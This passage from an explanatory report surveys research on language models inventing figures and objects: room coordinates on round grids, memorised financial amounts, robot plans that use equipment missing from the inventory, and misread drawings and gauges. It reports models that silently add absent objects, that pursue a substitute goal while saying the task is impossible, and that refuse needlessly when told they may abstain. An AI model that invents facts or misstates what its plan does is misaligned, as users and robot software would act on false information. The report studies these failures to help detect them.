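The wording of the prompt affected furniture positions more than the room type did. When Miura asked the models to walk along the walls, both put furniture against the walls everywhere, including in living rooms, where real furniture tends to stand away from them. Between 34% and 43% of Qwen's objects and between 36% and 82% of Gemma's also ended up partly outside the room. The neutral walk-through gave the most realistic differences between room types, with scores of 0.677 and 0.345. Rephrasing a request for a furnished office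 may therefore change the arrangement, even if the new wording adds no information about the office.

Miura also tested how much the generated positions would help a robot find an object. The robot searches a room divided into a 16 by 16 grid, starting with the cells where the object most often stood in other rooms. Without this information, it would search 50.2% of the room on average before finding the object. Positions from other real rooms of the same type reduced this to between 20.9% and 34.7%, depending on the type. Positions from Qwen's rooms reduced it only to between 42.5% and 46.6%, and those from Gemma's to between 43.3% and 48.7%. Spreading each prediction over neighbouring cells helped both models, but the real rooms remained better throughout. The generated positions are better than random, but much less useful than positions from a few real offices.

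### Coordinates on a 5 cm grid

Every coordinate that Qwen and Gemma wrote for a kitchen was a multiple of 0.05 m, whereas only 29% of coordinates in real kitchens were. That 29% is a little above the 20% expected if coordinates had two decimals and all final digits were equally common. The models also reused their numbers. Across 200 kitchens, Qwen wrote 109 different coordinate values and Gemma 49, compared with 605 in the real kitchens.

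Part of the explanation seems to be that a number becomes more probable once the model has written it. Miura moved each object in Qwen's kitchens up to the wall it was supposed to touch, which made the layouts more consistent. Yet the model assigned the corrected version a higher probability than the original in only 8.5% of kitchens. The correction increased the number of different values in the kitchens from 107 to 154. An object touching the far wall has its centre at the room's depth minus half the object's depth, and that number often appears nowhere else in the plan.

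The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the originals were the model's own output and almost any edit would make them less probable. The model's probabilities also depended on the walls. When Miura moved objects the same distances in random directions, the probability fell much further.

Qwen assigned its own kitchens a far higher probability than real ones with the same number of objects. The average gap was 86.1 nats, where each nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7. When Miura rounded both sets to the nearest 0.25 m, the gap fell to 7.1 nats. Nearly all of the gap was therefore due to the rounder, more repetitive numbers in Qwen's kitchens. The same rounding reduced Gemma's gap from 252.8 to 113.8 nats, so something else also contributed to Gemma's gap.

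Miura's results suggest that a model's probabilities are a poor guide to which of several layouts is the most realistic. In another test, Miura moved all the furniture in real rooms to within 0.35 m of the centre, so that the objects overlapped in a heap. Qwen gave the heap a higher probability than the real layout in 97% of offices and 91% of living rooms, and Gemma did so in roughly three-quarters of each. Heaping the furniture makes the coordinates more alike, which probably made them easier to predict.

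### Naming the wall before or after the coordinates

If a sideboard 0.60 m deep stands against the south wall, its centre must be 0.30 m from that wall. If a model puts the centre 0.85 m from the wall and then writes that the sideboard touches it, the plan contradicts itself, because the coordinates leave a gap of 0.55 m. That was the median gap for Qwen when it wrote the coordinates first and named the wall afterwards.

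Miura measured consistency as the fraction of objects that stood within 0.15 m of the wall specified for them. The table shows how this fraction changed depending on what came before the coordinates.

| Before the coordinates | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| No wall; the model named one afterwards | 0.244 | 0.467 |
| A wall the model chose | 0.429 | 0.905 |
| A wall given in the prompt | 0.896 | 0.989 |

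When the wall came last, the models still did better than chance, which was 0.093 for Qwen and 0.161 for Gemma. For 64% of Qwen's objects, the named wall was at least the nearest one. But most of the statements were wrong by Miura's measure.

The order of the wall and coordinate fields matters because a model that writes the coordinates first has to work out which wall they put the object against, while one that names the wall first can choose coordinates to suit it. Gemma's consistency almost doubled when Miura swapped the two fields and changed nothing else.

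Qwen often named one wall for an object but gave coordinates that put it nearest to another. Anyone who checked only the totals would have missed these contradictions, because Qwen named each wall almost exactly as often as its coordinates put objects nearest to that wall.

For the last row of the table, Miura gave the models the dimensions of 565 real rooms, along with the objects in each room, their footprints and the wall each one touched. When the prompt left out the walls, the models put only 22.5% (Qwen) and 34.9% (Gemma) of the objects against the right one, barely more than expected by chance. They could turn a stated wall into coordinates, but they couldn't infer the wall from the other details. If a user knows that the piano is against the east wall, it therefore helps to say so in the prompt, because the model will probably put it there if told but is unlikely to otherwise.

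The models were worse at keeping furniture inside the room. An object lies inside the room if its centre is at least half its width from the side walls and half its depth from the other two. The prompt without walls required only that every object lie entirely within the room, and all but one of the 3,549 objects were small enough to fit. Qwen still placed 26% of objects partly outside, and Gemma 11%.

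With the walls restored, the figures were 32% and 13%. Telling the models that keeping objects inside the room took priority made almost no difference, and repeating the requirement for every object reduced Qwen's figure only to 28%. Miura concludes that coordinates from a language model always need a geometric check, in which ordinary code tests whether objects lie inside the room or overlap.

### A chair that follows its desk

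In one experiment, Miura tested how invented positions depend on real ones. Miura gave the models the dimensions and door of a real bedroom and the position of one object, such as the desk, then asked for the rest of the furniture. In a second prompt, Miura moved the desk to another wall to see whether the chair, which neither prompt mentioned, would move with it.

When Miura moved the desk, the chair moved by an average of 69% of the desk's displacement in Qwen's layouts and 82% in Gemma's, across 136 bedrooms with five layouts for each prompt. When Miura moved the bed instead, the bedside table moved by 79% and 92% of the bed's displacement, respectively, while the chair moved in the opposite direction to the bed. Moving the bedside table, however, left the bed almost where it was.

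This was the most realistic behaviour in the study, but it makes invented furniture harder to recognise in a plan. If a user gives the true position of the desk, an invented chair will probably appear in a sensible place next to it. The chair then seems to be based on information about the room, when the model has only followed the usual arrangement of desks and chairs. Similarly, a model might place an invented piano in the village hall according to the position of the stage.

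Miura ran this experiment only on bedrooms and with three related or unrelated pairs. The wider study covers only two models of similar size, and larger or commercial ones may do better. The prompts were all in English, the output always had the same rigid format, and every room was a rectangle. The finding about distance from the walls rests on four room types. The two models got this distance wrong in different ways, so a third might get it wrong in another way.

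### Small digits and stock figures

Besides round values, language models also tend to write small digits. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, connect this with Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many collections of real figures:

P(first digit is d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

The formula gives 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a large collection of text used to train language models. They then gave six open models more than 7,000 arithmetic problems whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often. The models wrote too many small digits. In answers from Mistral-7B, a small model, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%.

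The bias was stronger where the models went wrong, and the first incorrect digits in their answers came close to following Benford's law. In one example, a Llama model was asked for the last number in a list ending in 1.81 and 8.26, and it answered 1.81. Shao and colleagues traced much of the bias to a small set of components in the models' later layers. Switching these off reduced the bias and corrected some answers, which is good evidence that the components contribute to the errors.

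The study used problems with right answers, so it doesn't show which digits a model writes when it invents a room. A preference for small digits also doesn't explain Miura's grid, where the coordinates end in 0 or 5. Real measurements often start with small digits too, so a small first digit, such as the 1 in a hall depth of 12 m, would be a poor warning sign.

Training on the documents of one profession can make a model invent many more figures. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) took a version of Mistral-7B that could already follow instructions and trained it further on about 1,000 examples of financial writing. They had both the original and the retrained model summarize 240 financial texts, and used a program to flag summaries containing currency amounts that it couldn't trace to the text. The program flagged 5.4% of the original model's summaries and 82.5% of the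 retrained model's. Most of the 5.4% were probably false alarms, where the model had copied the amount correctly.

Half the texts contained no amounts, so any amount in their summaries was invented. The original model included an amount in 0.8% of these summaries, and the retrained model did so in 96.7%. One passage reported that a company's data-centre revenue had grown by 142%. The retrained model gave total revenue of 1.3 billion dollars and growth of 13%, while the original model repeated the 142%.

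Li and Liu also trained a version on financial questions and calculation exercises to see whether skill with numbers would help. The program flagged 90.8% of this version's summaries according to the paper's tables, though the abstract gives 98%. Li and Liu conclude that teaching arithmetic makes the problem worse, but their breakdown is less clear. On texts without amounts, the rate fell from 96.7% to 90.0%. The overall increase came entirely from texts with amounts, where the model often invented one even though it had amounts to copy.

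The retrained models often repeated the same invented amounts. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the first model's summaries and "USD 1011 million" in half of the second's, whatever the text was about. Li and Liu suggest that the models had learned that a financial summary contains revenue, cash flow and growth, and supplied memorised values when the text had none. They didn't trace these values to particular training examples. Seven of the eight dollar amounts they list begin with a 1, which would fit the bias towards small digits, but those amounts could also have come from the training examples.

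The study covers one small model, and the extent of the damage may depend on that model's training data. Its result agrees with that of Ahmed and colleagues, who found that extra training on questions always paired with the right image made a model answer every question about a black image. In both cases, the training seems to have taught the model to answer as if the information were always there. If a company trains a model on finished seating plans that all state the size of the hall, the model might always state a size, even when it hasn't been given one.

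### Warning signs in the numbers

Every length in the village hall plan, from the 0.5 m chair to the 12 m depth, is a multiple of 0.1 m. Miura's kitchens suggest that this is a little suspicious, but people also round. A caretaker who measures the hall with a tape may well write down 12 m by 8 m, and would probably round the stage and the doors too. Because someone who rounds one measurement usually rounds the others, it is useless as evidence here to calculate the odds as if each coordinate were independent. With a 29% chance of each coordinate in a real kitchen being on the 5 cm grid, that calculation would put ten out of ten on it about four times in a million. The 29% also comes from annotated floor plans, and a person describing a room from memory would surely use rounder figures.

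Round values are more informative when the user has supplied dimensions that aren't round. Suppose the hall is 11.87 m deep and the plan puts a table 0.70 m deep against the far wall. The table's centre should be at 11.87 − 0.35 = 11.52 m. If the plan gives 11.50 m, the model has either rounded the result or never done the subtraction. The 2 cm makes no practical difference, but if every position in the plan is round, the reader should check whether any of them depend on the hall's actual depth.

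Repeated dimensions are better evidence of invention, since unrelated halls seldom have the same width and depth. A user with a single plan can't see the repetition, but a company that runs a planning service could record the dimensions its model gives when users supply none, and look for pairs that recur. Li and Liu recommend a similar audit, and treat any figure that appears in more than 10% of outputs, whatever the input, as a sign of memorised values. Some real dimensions also repeat, because builders reuse house designs and chairs come in standard sizes. Repetition also makes resampling, or asking the same question several times, less reliable, because the model may give the same default each time.

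An audit of this kind can catch invented figures that don't look rounded. "USD 1011 million" seems precise enough to have come from a set of accounts, and someone reading a single summary couldn't tell from the number itself that it was invented. It can be detected only because it appears in half of all summaries.

A reader with only one plan can check it without visiting the room by comparing its descriptions with its coordinates. If the text puts the sideboard against the north wall but the coordinates leave it half a metre away, at least one of them is wrong. The contradiction doesn't show which, and it doesn't prove that a model invented the position, because people make such mistakes too.

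The absence of contradictions is much weaker evidence that a room is real. Gemma's consistency rose from 0.467 to 0.905 when it named the wall first, but the rooms were still invented. The same change to a planning tool could remove most of the visible contradictions and make invented rooms harder for users to recognise.

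## Equipment that is not in the room

Even when a user lists everything in a room, a model can write a plan that uses equipment that isn't on the list. This error is easier to catch than those a model makes when it has no drawing or dimensions to work from, because software can compare the plan with the list.

Most research on this error concerns household robots. A language model turns a request into goals, and other software works out the robot's movements. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone telling a robot to put the knives in the dishwasher in a home that doesn't have one. If the plan assumes a dishwasher, the robot may leave the knives in an empty cupboard or try to press buttons on a bare wall.

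### Tasks that don't match the inventory

Each prompt in HEAL contains a task and an *inventory*, which lists the objects in the scene, each with its current state and the states it can take, such as clean or dirty. The model replies with the conditions that should hold at the end, for example that the soap is in the washing machine and the machine is on.

The researchers took existing tasks from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and created mismatches in four ways:

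| Change | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Add an absent object to the task | The task mentions a microwave that the clothes basket is supposedly near | The original goals |
| Remove a needed object from the inventory | The task is to wash clothes, but the inventory has no washing machine | No plan |
| Rename objects in the inventory | "Washing machine" becomes "washer" and "soap" becomes "detergent" | The original goals, with the new names |
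| Replace the whole inventory | The task is to put soap in the washing machine, but the inventory has only a table and a plate | No plan |

This produced 2,574 prompts, nearly half of them with a needed object removed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the added objects and the synonyms.

In many of these prompts, the user names the missing object. A washing machine in the plan then comes from the request, so it isn't strictly invented. The model's error is to follow the request without mentioning that it contradicts the inventory. If the task is to write an email and the model adds a keyboard that neither the task nor the inventory mentions, it has invented the keyboard. HEAL counts both errors as hallucinations.

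### The share of absent objects

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the errors with CHAIR, which other researchers had developed for image captions:

CHAIR = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

If 2 of the 8 objects named in a plan are absent, its score is 2/8 = 25%. If the plan named 20 objects, the same 2 would give only 10%. Because the score depends on the length of the plan, the researchers also used POPE, the share of the known absent objects that appeared in the model's output.

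A plan can have a low CHAIR score and still be impossible to carry out. A laundry plan that mentions seven objects in the room and a washing machine that isn't there scores 12.5%, but nobody could wash clothes by following it.

The researchers tested 12 models, all from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives CHAIR scores in VirtualHome for five of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering.

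| | Original prompts | Absent object added | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | Inventory replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
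| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 1.3% | 2.1% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 18.4% |

These models rarely mentioned absent objects when the inventory matched the task. For most of them, replacing the inventory caused the largest increase in such mentions, even though the mismatch should be most obvious then. This is probably because the correct response is to produce no plan, which the models seldom did. The pressure to answer questions about missing drawings is similar.

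Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored worst on the renamed objects, but many of those errors are less serious. A plan that refers to a "bucket" when the inventory has a "pail" will cause errors in software that looks objects up by name, but a person would understand it. One model used both words in the same plan, putting the detergent in the pail and placing the bucket next to the sink.

The models also included some missing objects in their plans more often than others. When both the soap and the washing machine were missing, they tended to include the washing machine and leave out the soap. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to how often words occur together in training text, since a laundry task without a washing machine is unusual.

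Scores were generally lower in BEHAVIOR, where the tasks specify what to move and where to put it, than in VirtualHome, where the model must work out which objects it needs for tasks such as writing an email. But even in BEHAVIOR, Llama-3.3-70B scored 45.0% when the researchers replaced the inventory, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero.

Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. With thinking switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled synonyms better but mentioned more absent objects when the task was impossible. The written reasoning of two small DeepSeek models suggests how this can happen. One wrote that the inventory had no washing machine but that the task implied one, then added it to the plan.

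### Present objects put to the wrong use

A model can avoid naming any absent object, and so get a perfect CHAIR score of 0%, but still produce a bad plan. Given the task "Turn on washing machine" and a scene with a bathroom and a shower, one model set the goal of turning on the shower. Another task was to remove the dust from a vehicle, but there was no vehicle, so the plan was to remove the dust from a bed and a door instead.

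In a third example, the task was to pick up a cat and stroke it. The model replied that there was no cat and it couldn't fulfil the goal, then set a goal of picking up a pair of trousers instead. A person reading the reply would learn that the cat was missing, but software that reads only the goals would send the robot to pick up the trousers.

To see how common such plans were, Chakraborty and colleagues counted how many of the replies without hallucinations declined the task or left the plan empty. When they had replaced the inventory, the share was 73.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19.0% for Llama-3.3-70B. The rest set goals for a task that the model should have rejected, so Gemini's CHAIR score of 6.0% makes it look more reliable than it was.

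When only a needed object was missing, the five models in this comparison had rates between 2.7% and 20.0%. That standard is rather strict, because part of a task may still be worth doing. For example, a robot that can't wash the clothes could still put them in the basket.

Substituting one object for another can be reasonable. If a village hall has no projector, a plan might use printed handouts. But the plan has to state that the projector is missing and that the handouts replace it, so that the user can decide whether to borrow a projector instead.

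### Telling the model what is missing

Chakraborty and colleagues tried two kinds of feedback on three small models. General feedback told the model that its answer was inconsistent with the scene and asked it to try again. Specific feedback named the absent objects. The table gives CHAIR scores in VirtualHome before and after feedback.

| | Change to the prompt | No feedback | General | Specific |
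|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Absent object added | 25.6% | 9.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Absent object added | 27.1% | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen-14B | Absent object added | 26.4% | 12.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Inventory replaced | 38.5% | 19.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Inventory replaced | 52.6% | 38.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen-14B | Inventory replaced | 50.6% | 18.9% | 20.8% |

Specific feedback almost solved the problem when the absent object was irrelevant to the task, because the model could leave it out. It worked much less well when everything the task needed was missing. The model then had to give up the plan, but it often kept planning with absent objects even after the feedback named them.

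Software must already know which objects are absent to write the specific feedback, so it could stop the plan itself instead of relying on the model to correct it. *GAVEL* (2026), a system that checks robot plans against a graph of the environment, corrects errors without asking the model again, because the graph used to find an error can also be used to determine the fix. That should work for a forgotten step such as opening a cupboard, but correcting the plan can't provide a washing machine that the house doesn't have.

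### Newer models

Models from 2026 still write plans that rely on absent objects. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models photographs of indoor scenes and instructions that a robot should not carry out. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot actions. In 1,250 of the instructions, the user asked for something that wasn't in the photograph, such as a rubber duck. On average, the models reported the problem or asked for clarification in only 41.3% of these cases.

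This figure isn't comparable with the HEAL scores, because it counts whole replies rather than objects, and because the models had to find the objects in a photograph. It may also be somewhat too low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the absent objects from the photographs, and if it overlooked an object that was there, a correct plan that used the object would count as an error.

Yeke and colleagues used another model to sort GPT-5.4's failures across all types of instruction. In 430 cases, GPT-5.4 had invented a target. In 287, it had planned to search for the object and then continued the plan as if the search would succeed. Searching can be sensible, since a duck that isn't on the table may be in the next room, but the plan then needs a step for when the search fails.

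Within the GPT-5.4 family, larger models abstained about as often as smaller ones, and increasing the reasoning effort made them abstain less. This agrees with the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash in HEAL. Yeke and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons for longer may find a workaround instead of recognising that the task is impossible.

Telling the models that they could abstain and adding examples had a much larger effect. The abstention rate across all types of instruction rose from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. Every instruction in this test called for abstention, though, so these rates don't show how often the same prompt would make a model refuse a task it could do. Ahmed and colleagues found that a similar prompt caused many needless refusals when the right image was attached.

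Absent objects seem to be a smaller problem when the inventory contains everything the task needs. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and three open models to plan 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, using only the listed objects. Between 83% and 100% of each model's plans contained at least one error, but references to non-existent objects or actions accounted for only a small share of the errors. More often, the models made errors such as having the robot pick up an egg while it was already holding a bowl, or pour from an empty container.

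### Checking a plan against the inventory

An inventory check compares every object the plan uses with the list of what is there. The checker writes down each object, how many the plan needs and what the plan does with it, then looks for each one in the inventory and checks whether its state meets the plan's requirements. In a constructed example, the village hall's inventory lists 80 stacking chairs, 6 trestle tables, a projector screen and a tea urn with a broken switch.

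| In the plan | In the inventory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set out 80 chairs | 80 stacking chairs | Enough chairs |
| Put the cakes on 8 folding tables | 6 trestle tables | Probably the same tables, but two too few |
| Connect the projector | Projector screen | No projector listed |
| Switch on the tea urn | Tea urn, broken switch | Listed, but unusable |
| "You won't need a microphone" | Nothing | Mentioned but not used, so no error |

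A program that only matched words would get several of these wrong. It would report the folding tables as absent because the names differ, and might count the projector as present because the word appears in "projector screen". It would also flag the microphone. HEAL's scoring has this last fault. In one example, the user told the robot not to bump into a printer that wasn't there. The model set the goal of not touching the printer, and HEAL counted the printer as a hallucination.

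Developers can avoid most confusion over names by giving each object an identifier and requiring the plan to use it. Lu and colleagues did this in their kitchen, after merging synonyms such as "cling wrap" and "plastic wrap". The checker still has to look up every identifier, because a model can invent one. In HEAL, the absent printer appeared in the plan as "printer.n.01_1", in the same format as the real objects.

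Checking states can also produce false alarms. HEAL flagged a plan to leave the chairs "arranged" because the simulator allowed a chair to be only clean, free, grabbed or occupied. Real chairs can be arranged, so the error was in using a state the simulator didn't include. That matters for the robot's software, but a person setting out the hall can ignore it.

The program that Lu and colleagues used goes through the plan one action at a time, because a static list also can't show whether an action is possible at a particular step. The program rejects any action or object that isn't available in the kitchen, tests whether the action is possible and then updates the state of the kitchen. If step 2 is to open the fridge and step 5 is to open it again, with no step in between to close it, the program reports an error at step 5.

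The check misses plans that misuse real objects. The shower is in the inventory and turning it on is normal, so the plan passes. Comparing the request with the inventory as well can catch the error before planning begins, because the inventory has no washing machine. This works when the user names the object. If the user only asks for clean clothes, someone has to work out that the task needs a washing machine.

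Errors that depend on the order of steps can also go undetected. Lu and colleagues describe a plan to slice raw chicken on a cutting board and later prepare salad on the same board without washing it. Every object is present and every action is possible, but the salad would be contaminated. When GPT-5.4 received feedback from the simulator after each step, errors that blocked an action fell from an average of 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but hidden errors like this one rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The researchers think the extra actions taken to fix the visible errors created more opportunities for hidden ones.

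The check also depends on an accurate inventory. If the caretaker forgot to list a projector that is in the cupboard, the check will raise a false alarm, and if somebody has borrowed a projector that is on the list, it will miss the error. The check should report an unlisted object as "not on the list" rather than "absent", so that the user knows to ask. GAVEL handles this uncertainty by estimating the probabilities of where unseen objects might be and updating them as the robot looks around.

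If there is no written inventory, a photograph can partly substitute for one. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) describes a checker that receives the plan and the robot's camera image and reports steps that the image contradicts, such as picking up a milk carton when none is visible. But the checker is also a model reading an image, so it can make the kind of error it is meant to catch. A photograph also doesn't show what is inside closed cupboards.

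### A robot that looks up each object

Bozcuoğlu and Liu (2025), in *RecipeMasterLLM*, built a planner that checks the inventory while the robot carries out the plan. They trained CodeLLaMa 13B, a small open model, to write plans in the vocabulary of RoboEarth, a database of actions, objects and places for robots. The database also holds a record of the room. Before each action, the robot's control program queries the database to find out whether the robot can perform the action, which object it involves and where that object is.

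If the plan includes an object that isn't in the room's record, or a term that RoboEarth doesn't contain, the query fails or returns nothing. The system then marks the plan as unusable and asks the model for another. Bozcuoğlu and Liu ran each of four requests 100 times:

| Request | Usable plans out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Perceive the objects on the dining table | 97 |
| Serve me a drink | 88 |
| Serve me the red small fruit | 76 |
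| Clean the dining table | 73 |

If each attempt to plan the table cleaning had an independent 27% chance of failing, about 2% of requests would still lack a usable plan after three attempts. But if the model tends to repeat the same mistake, asking again will help less.

A plan can be usable in this sense and still be bad. In the table-cleaning example, the robot moves every object on the dining table to the bin. The queries succeed because the objects and the bin all exist, but the plan would throw away mugs that someone clearing the table for dinner would want to keep. For "Serve me a drink", the model chose a mug from a scene whose listed contents included fruit, a vase and headphones but no drink. Bozcuoğlu and Liu count this as correct, although the queries don't test whether the mug contained anything.

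The plan for serving the drink also labelled the mug as a bottle and the table as a bed. Both labels are valid RoboEarth terms, so a check that only tests whether a term exists would accept them. To catch this error, the checker would have to compare the labels with the room's record of each object.

In *SG-CoT* (2026), the model queries a graph of the detected objects while reasoning, before it commits to an action. This should keep some invented objects out of the plan, but a final check is still useful because the model may not look up every object it uses.

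### Laboratory equipment

The same check could apply to laboratory protocols, where a plan may call for a centrifuge or a plate reader that the laboratory doesn't own. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in a simulated biology laboratory. The models chose one operation at a time, such as drawing up liquid or moving a plate. Before each operation ran, software checked the volumes, the state of the pipette tip, the risk of contamination and the order in which the model used the devices. It also checked that the model had observed the laboratory recently enough, which addresses the problem of an outdated inventory.

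Even with these checks, average scores ranged from 59% to 85%, depending on the model and the software that connected it to the laboratory. Each score is based on only 10 to 30 experiments, so small differences between models mean little. The models had a fixed set of permitted operations, and the researchers didn't remove any equipment that an experiment needed. The scores therefore can't show how often a model would write a plan that uses a centrifuge the laboratory doesn't have.

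A laboratory could borrow HEAL's method to test whether a model is using the equipment list. It would take a protocol that needs the centrifuge, delete the centrifuge from the list and ask the model for the protocol again. If the new version still spins the samples, the model isn't using the list. If it filters them instead, someone has to check that filtering suits the experiment and that the reply mentions the change.

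## Dimensions read from real drawings

Suppose the user does attach a drawing of the village hall, and it gives the depth as 14.2 m. The model no longer has to invent a depth, but it can still give a wrong one. It might misread the number as 12.4 m, give the depth of the kitchen instead, or write 12 m because many halls are about that deep. Only the last of these is an invented detail, but the user can't tell from the reply which mistake the model made. Comparing the number with the drawing catches all three mistakes. That is quick for one number on one sheet, but a building project can have hundreds of dimensions spread over dozens of sheets.

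### Finding a value in a set of drawings

The best current models read clean construction drawings well. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on drawings from real infrastructure projects such as bridges and tunnels. Each question has six options, of which one to four are correct, and a model scores only if it selects exactly the right ones. A random guess has a 1 in 56 chance of scoring. The wrong options are values that a particular mistake would produce, such as measuring a height from the wrong level.

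The researchers asked 330 of the questions in two ways. The model either received the few sheets it needed plus two similar sheets it didn't need, or had to search a set of about 30 pages by opening them and zooming in. GPT-6 Astra answered 96.1% correctly with the sheets supplied and 94.5% when it had to search. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, fell from 40.0% to 8.2%. It also failed most of the short questions about single facts when it had to search, so it helps to pick out the relevant sheets before using a small model on a large set.

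These scores give the share of questions answered correctly, not the share of dimensions read correctly. The short questions come closer to measuring how often a model gets one value right, because they have no options to choose from. Astra answered 95.6% of them correctly when searching the whole set. If a plan needed ten such values and the errors were independent, all ten would be right about 64% of the time. A drawing of a village hall may be easier to read than one of a bridge, but the test pages were clean prints from the designers' files, and a creased photocopy would be harder.

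The models needed the drawings to answer. On 122 of the questions, three GPT models scored between 87.7% and 95.9% with the page and about 12% without it. In the chest X-ray benchmark discussed earlier, by contrast, a model could often answer the questions without an image.

A model can also read every value correctly and still get the total wrong. One question was how many trees stood on certain stretches of a road's central reservation, which ran across two sheets. One sheet showed three groups of four trees and the other showed four groups, but one group appeared on both, so the answer is (3 + 4 − 1) × 4 = 24. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, when they had to search the whole set of drawings, opened all the right pages and answered every short question correctly, including which group appeared twice. Both still answered 28, which counts that group twice. Checking each value against the drawings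 would not have revealed the error.

### Revising a drawing

Models did much worse when they had to update a drawing. In 19 tasks, Zheng and colleagues gave them the editable file of one page, images of related pages and a change, such as widening a slab from 325 cm to 350 cm. The models had to produce the updated page. A wider slab can need more reinforcing bars, longer bars and more steel, so one change affects many values. The table shows how the models handled the values that should have changed.

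| | Left at the old value | Replaced correctly | Wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 18% | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 40% | 26% |

The two GPT-6 models removed just over 80% of the outdated values but wrote only about half of the new ones correctly. They could usually tell which values the change affected, but often miscalculated the replacements. In one task, Astra gave the length of a bar as 7,902 mm instead of 8,712 mm and left another bar unchanged, which made every total wrong. The 48% score for new values may be too high, because the scoring program looks for the right value anywhere on the page and doesn't check whether it belongs to the right bar.

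Outdated values are hard to catch because a reader who checks the sources will find them on the old page. If the user mentions that builders have extended the hall by 2 m since the drawing was made, every dimension that depends on the hall's depth needs recalculating, preferably with ordinary code.

### Right number, wrong object

Misread digits seem to cause only a small share of the errors. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models 377 questions about 107 large drawings of machines, buildings and transport projects. The models had to write their own answers, which counted only if everything essential was correct. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 52.65%. Newer models would probably do better, since GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% on CivilCADBench's single-page questions and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.2%.

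Li and colleagues sorted a sample of errors by where the answer went wrong. The examples from the hall are made up.

| What went wrong | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text, a number or a symbol | 12.1% | 14.2 m becomes 12.4 m |
| Matching it to an object | 17.2% | The kitchen's depth is given for the hall |
| Working out how objects relate | 47.3% | A height above the stage is taken as a height above the hall floor |
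| Combining the facts into an answer | 23.4% | The total floor area leaves out the lobby |

The researchers chose questions that depend on relations between objects, so simple lookups would produce a different mix of errors. But a reader who only checks that a number appears somewhere on the drawing would miss many of these errors.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a closer look helps, using four models and three ways of giving them enlarged parts of the drawing.

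| Method | Average accuracy | Usual requests per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole drawing only | 36.38% | 1 |
| Whole drawing and four fixed, overlapping crops | 49.34% | 1 |
| Locate up to two likely regions, then reread them | 41.43% | 3 |
| Search for several regions, then reread up to two | 49.74% | 3 |

Searching and rereading barely outperformed four fixed crops, although it took three requests instead of one. Locating a likely region first reduced accuracy on mechanical drawings from 44.12% to 36.47%, possibly because a model that picks the wrong region then relies too heavily on it.

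The fixed crops added 13 points. If the sample of errors is typical of these four models, misread text and symbols account for only about 8 points of their errors, so the crops probably corrected other errors too. For example, an enlarged view may show more clearly where a dimension line ends, and so which wall it refers to. Zheng and colleagues got a similar result with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which receives images at low resolution. Sending each page with its four quarters enlarged raised its score on whole sets from 43.1% to 58.7%.

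### One tick out

A user may send a photograph of a tape measure instead of a drawing. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MeasureBench, a test of reading rulers, gauges, clocks and other instruments. The best of 18 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 30.2% of the 1,272 real photographs correctly. It gave the right unit for 96.2% of them but the right value for only 30.7%, so a correct unit did not indicate a correct reading. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

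Many of the errors were small. One model wrote that an ammeter might show 4.4, 4.6 or 4.45 A, then answered 4.4 A, one tick below the correct 4.5 A. A one-tick error hardly matters on a tape marked in millimetres, but it could be a metre on a drawing's scale bar marked in metres.

Explaining how to read each instrument raised Gemini's score only from 30.2% to 31.8%, and letting models reason for longer made little difference. Lin and colleagues conclude that the errors came from poor perception of detail rather than ignorance of the procedure. Gemini read 80.2% of digital displays correctly, compared with 21.9% of linear scales such as rulers. For a user who has already measured the hall, typing the number is therefore more reliable than sending a photograph of the tape.

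Two errors can also cancel out. Gemini correctly read a measuring cylinder as 66 mL, but its explanation contained the wrong spacing between the lines and a second mistake that offset the first. For example, counting three lines above 60 mL at 2 mL each gives the same reading as counting six lines at 1 mL each. A test that marks only the final answer counts this as a success, although the same method could give a wrong answer for the next cylinder.

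### Typical values in place of drawn ones

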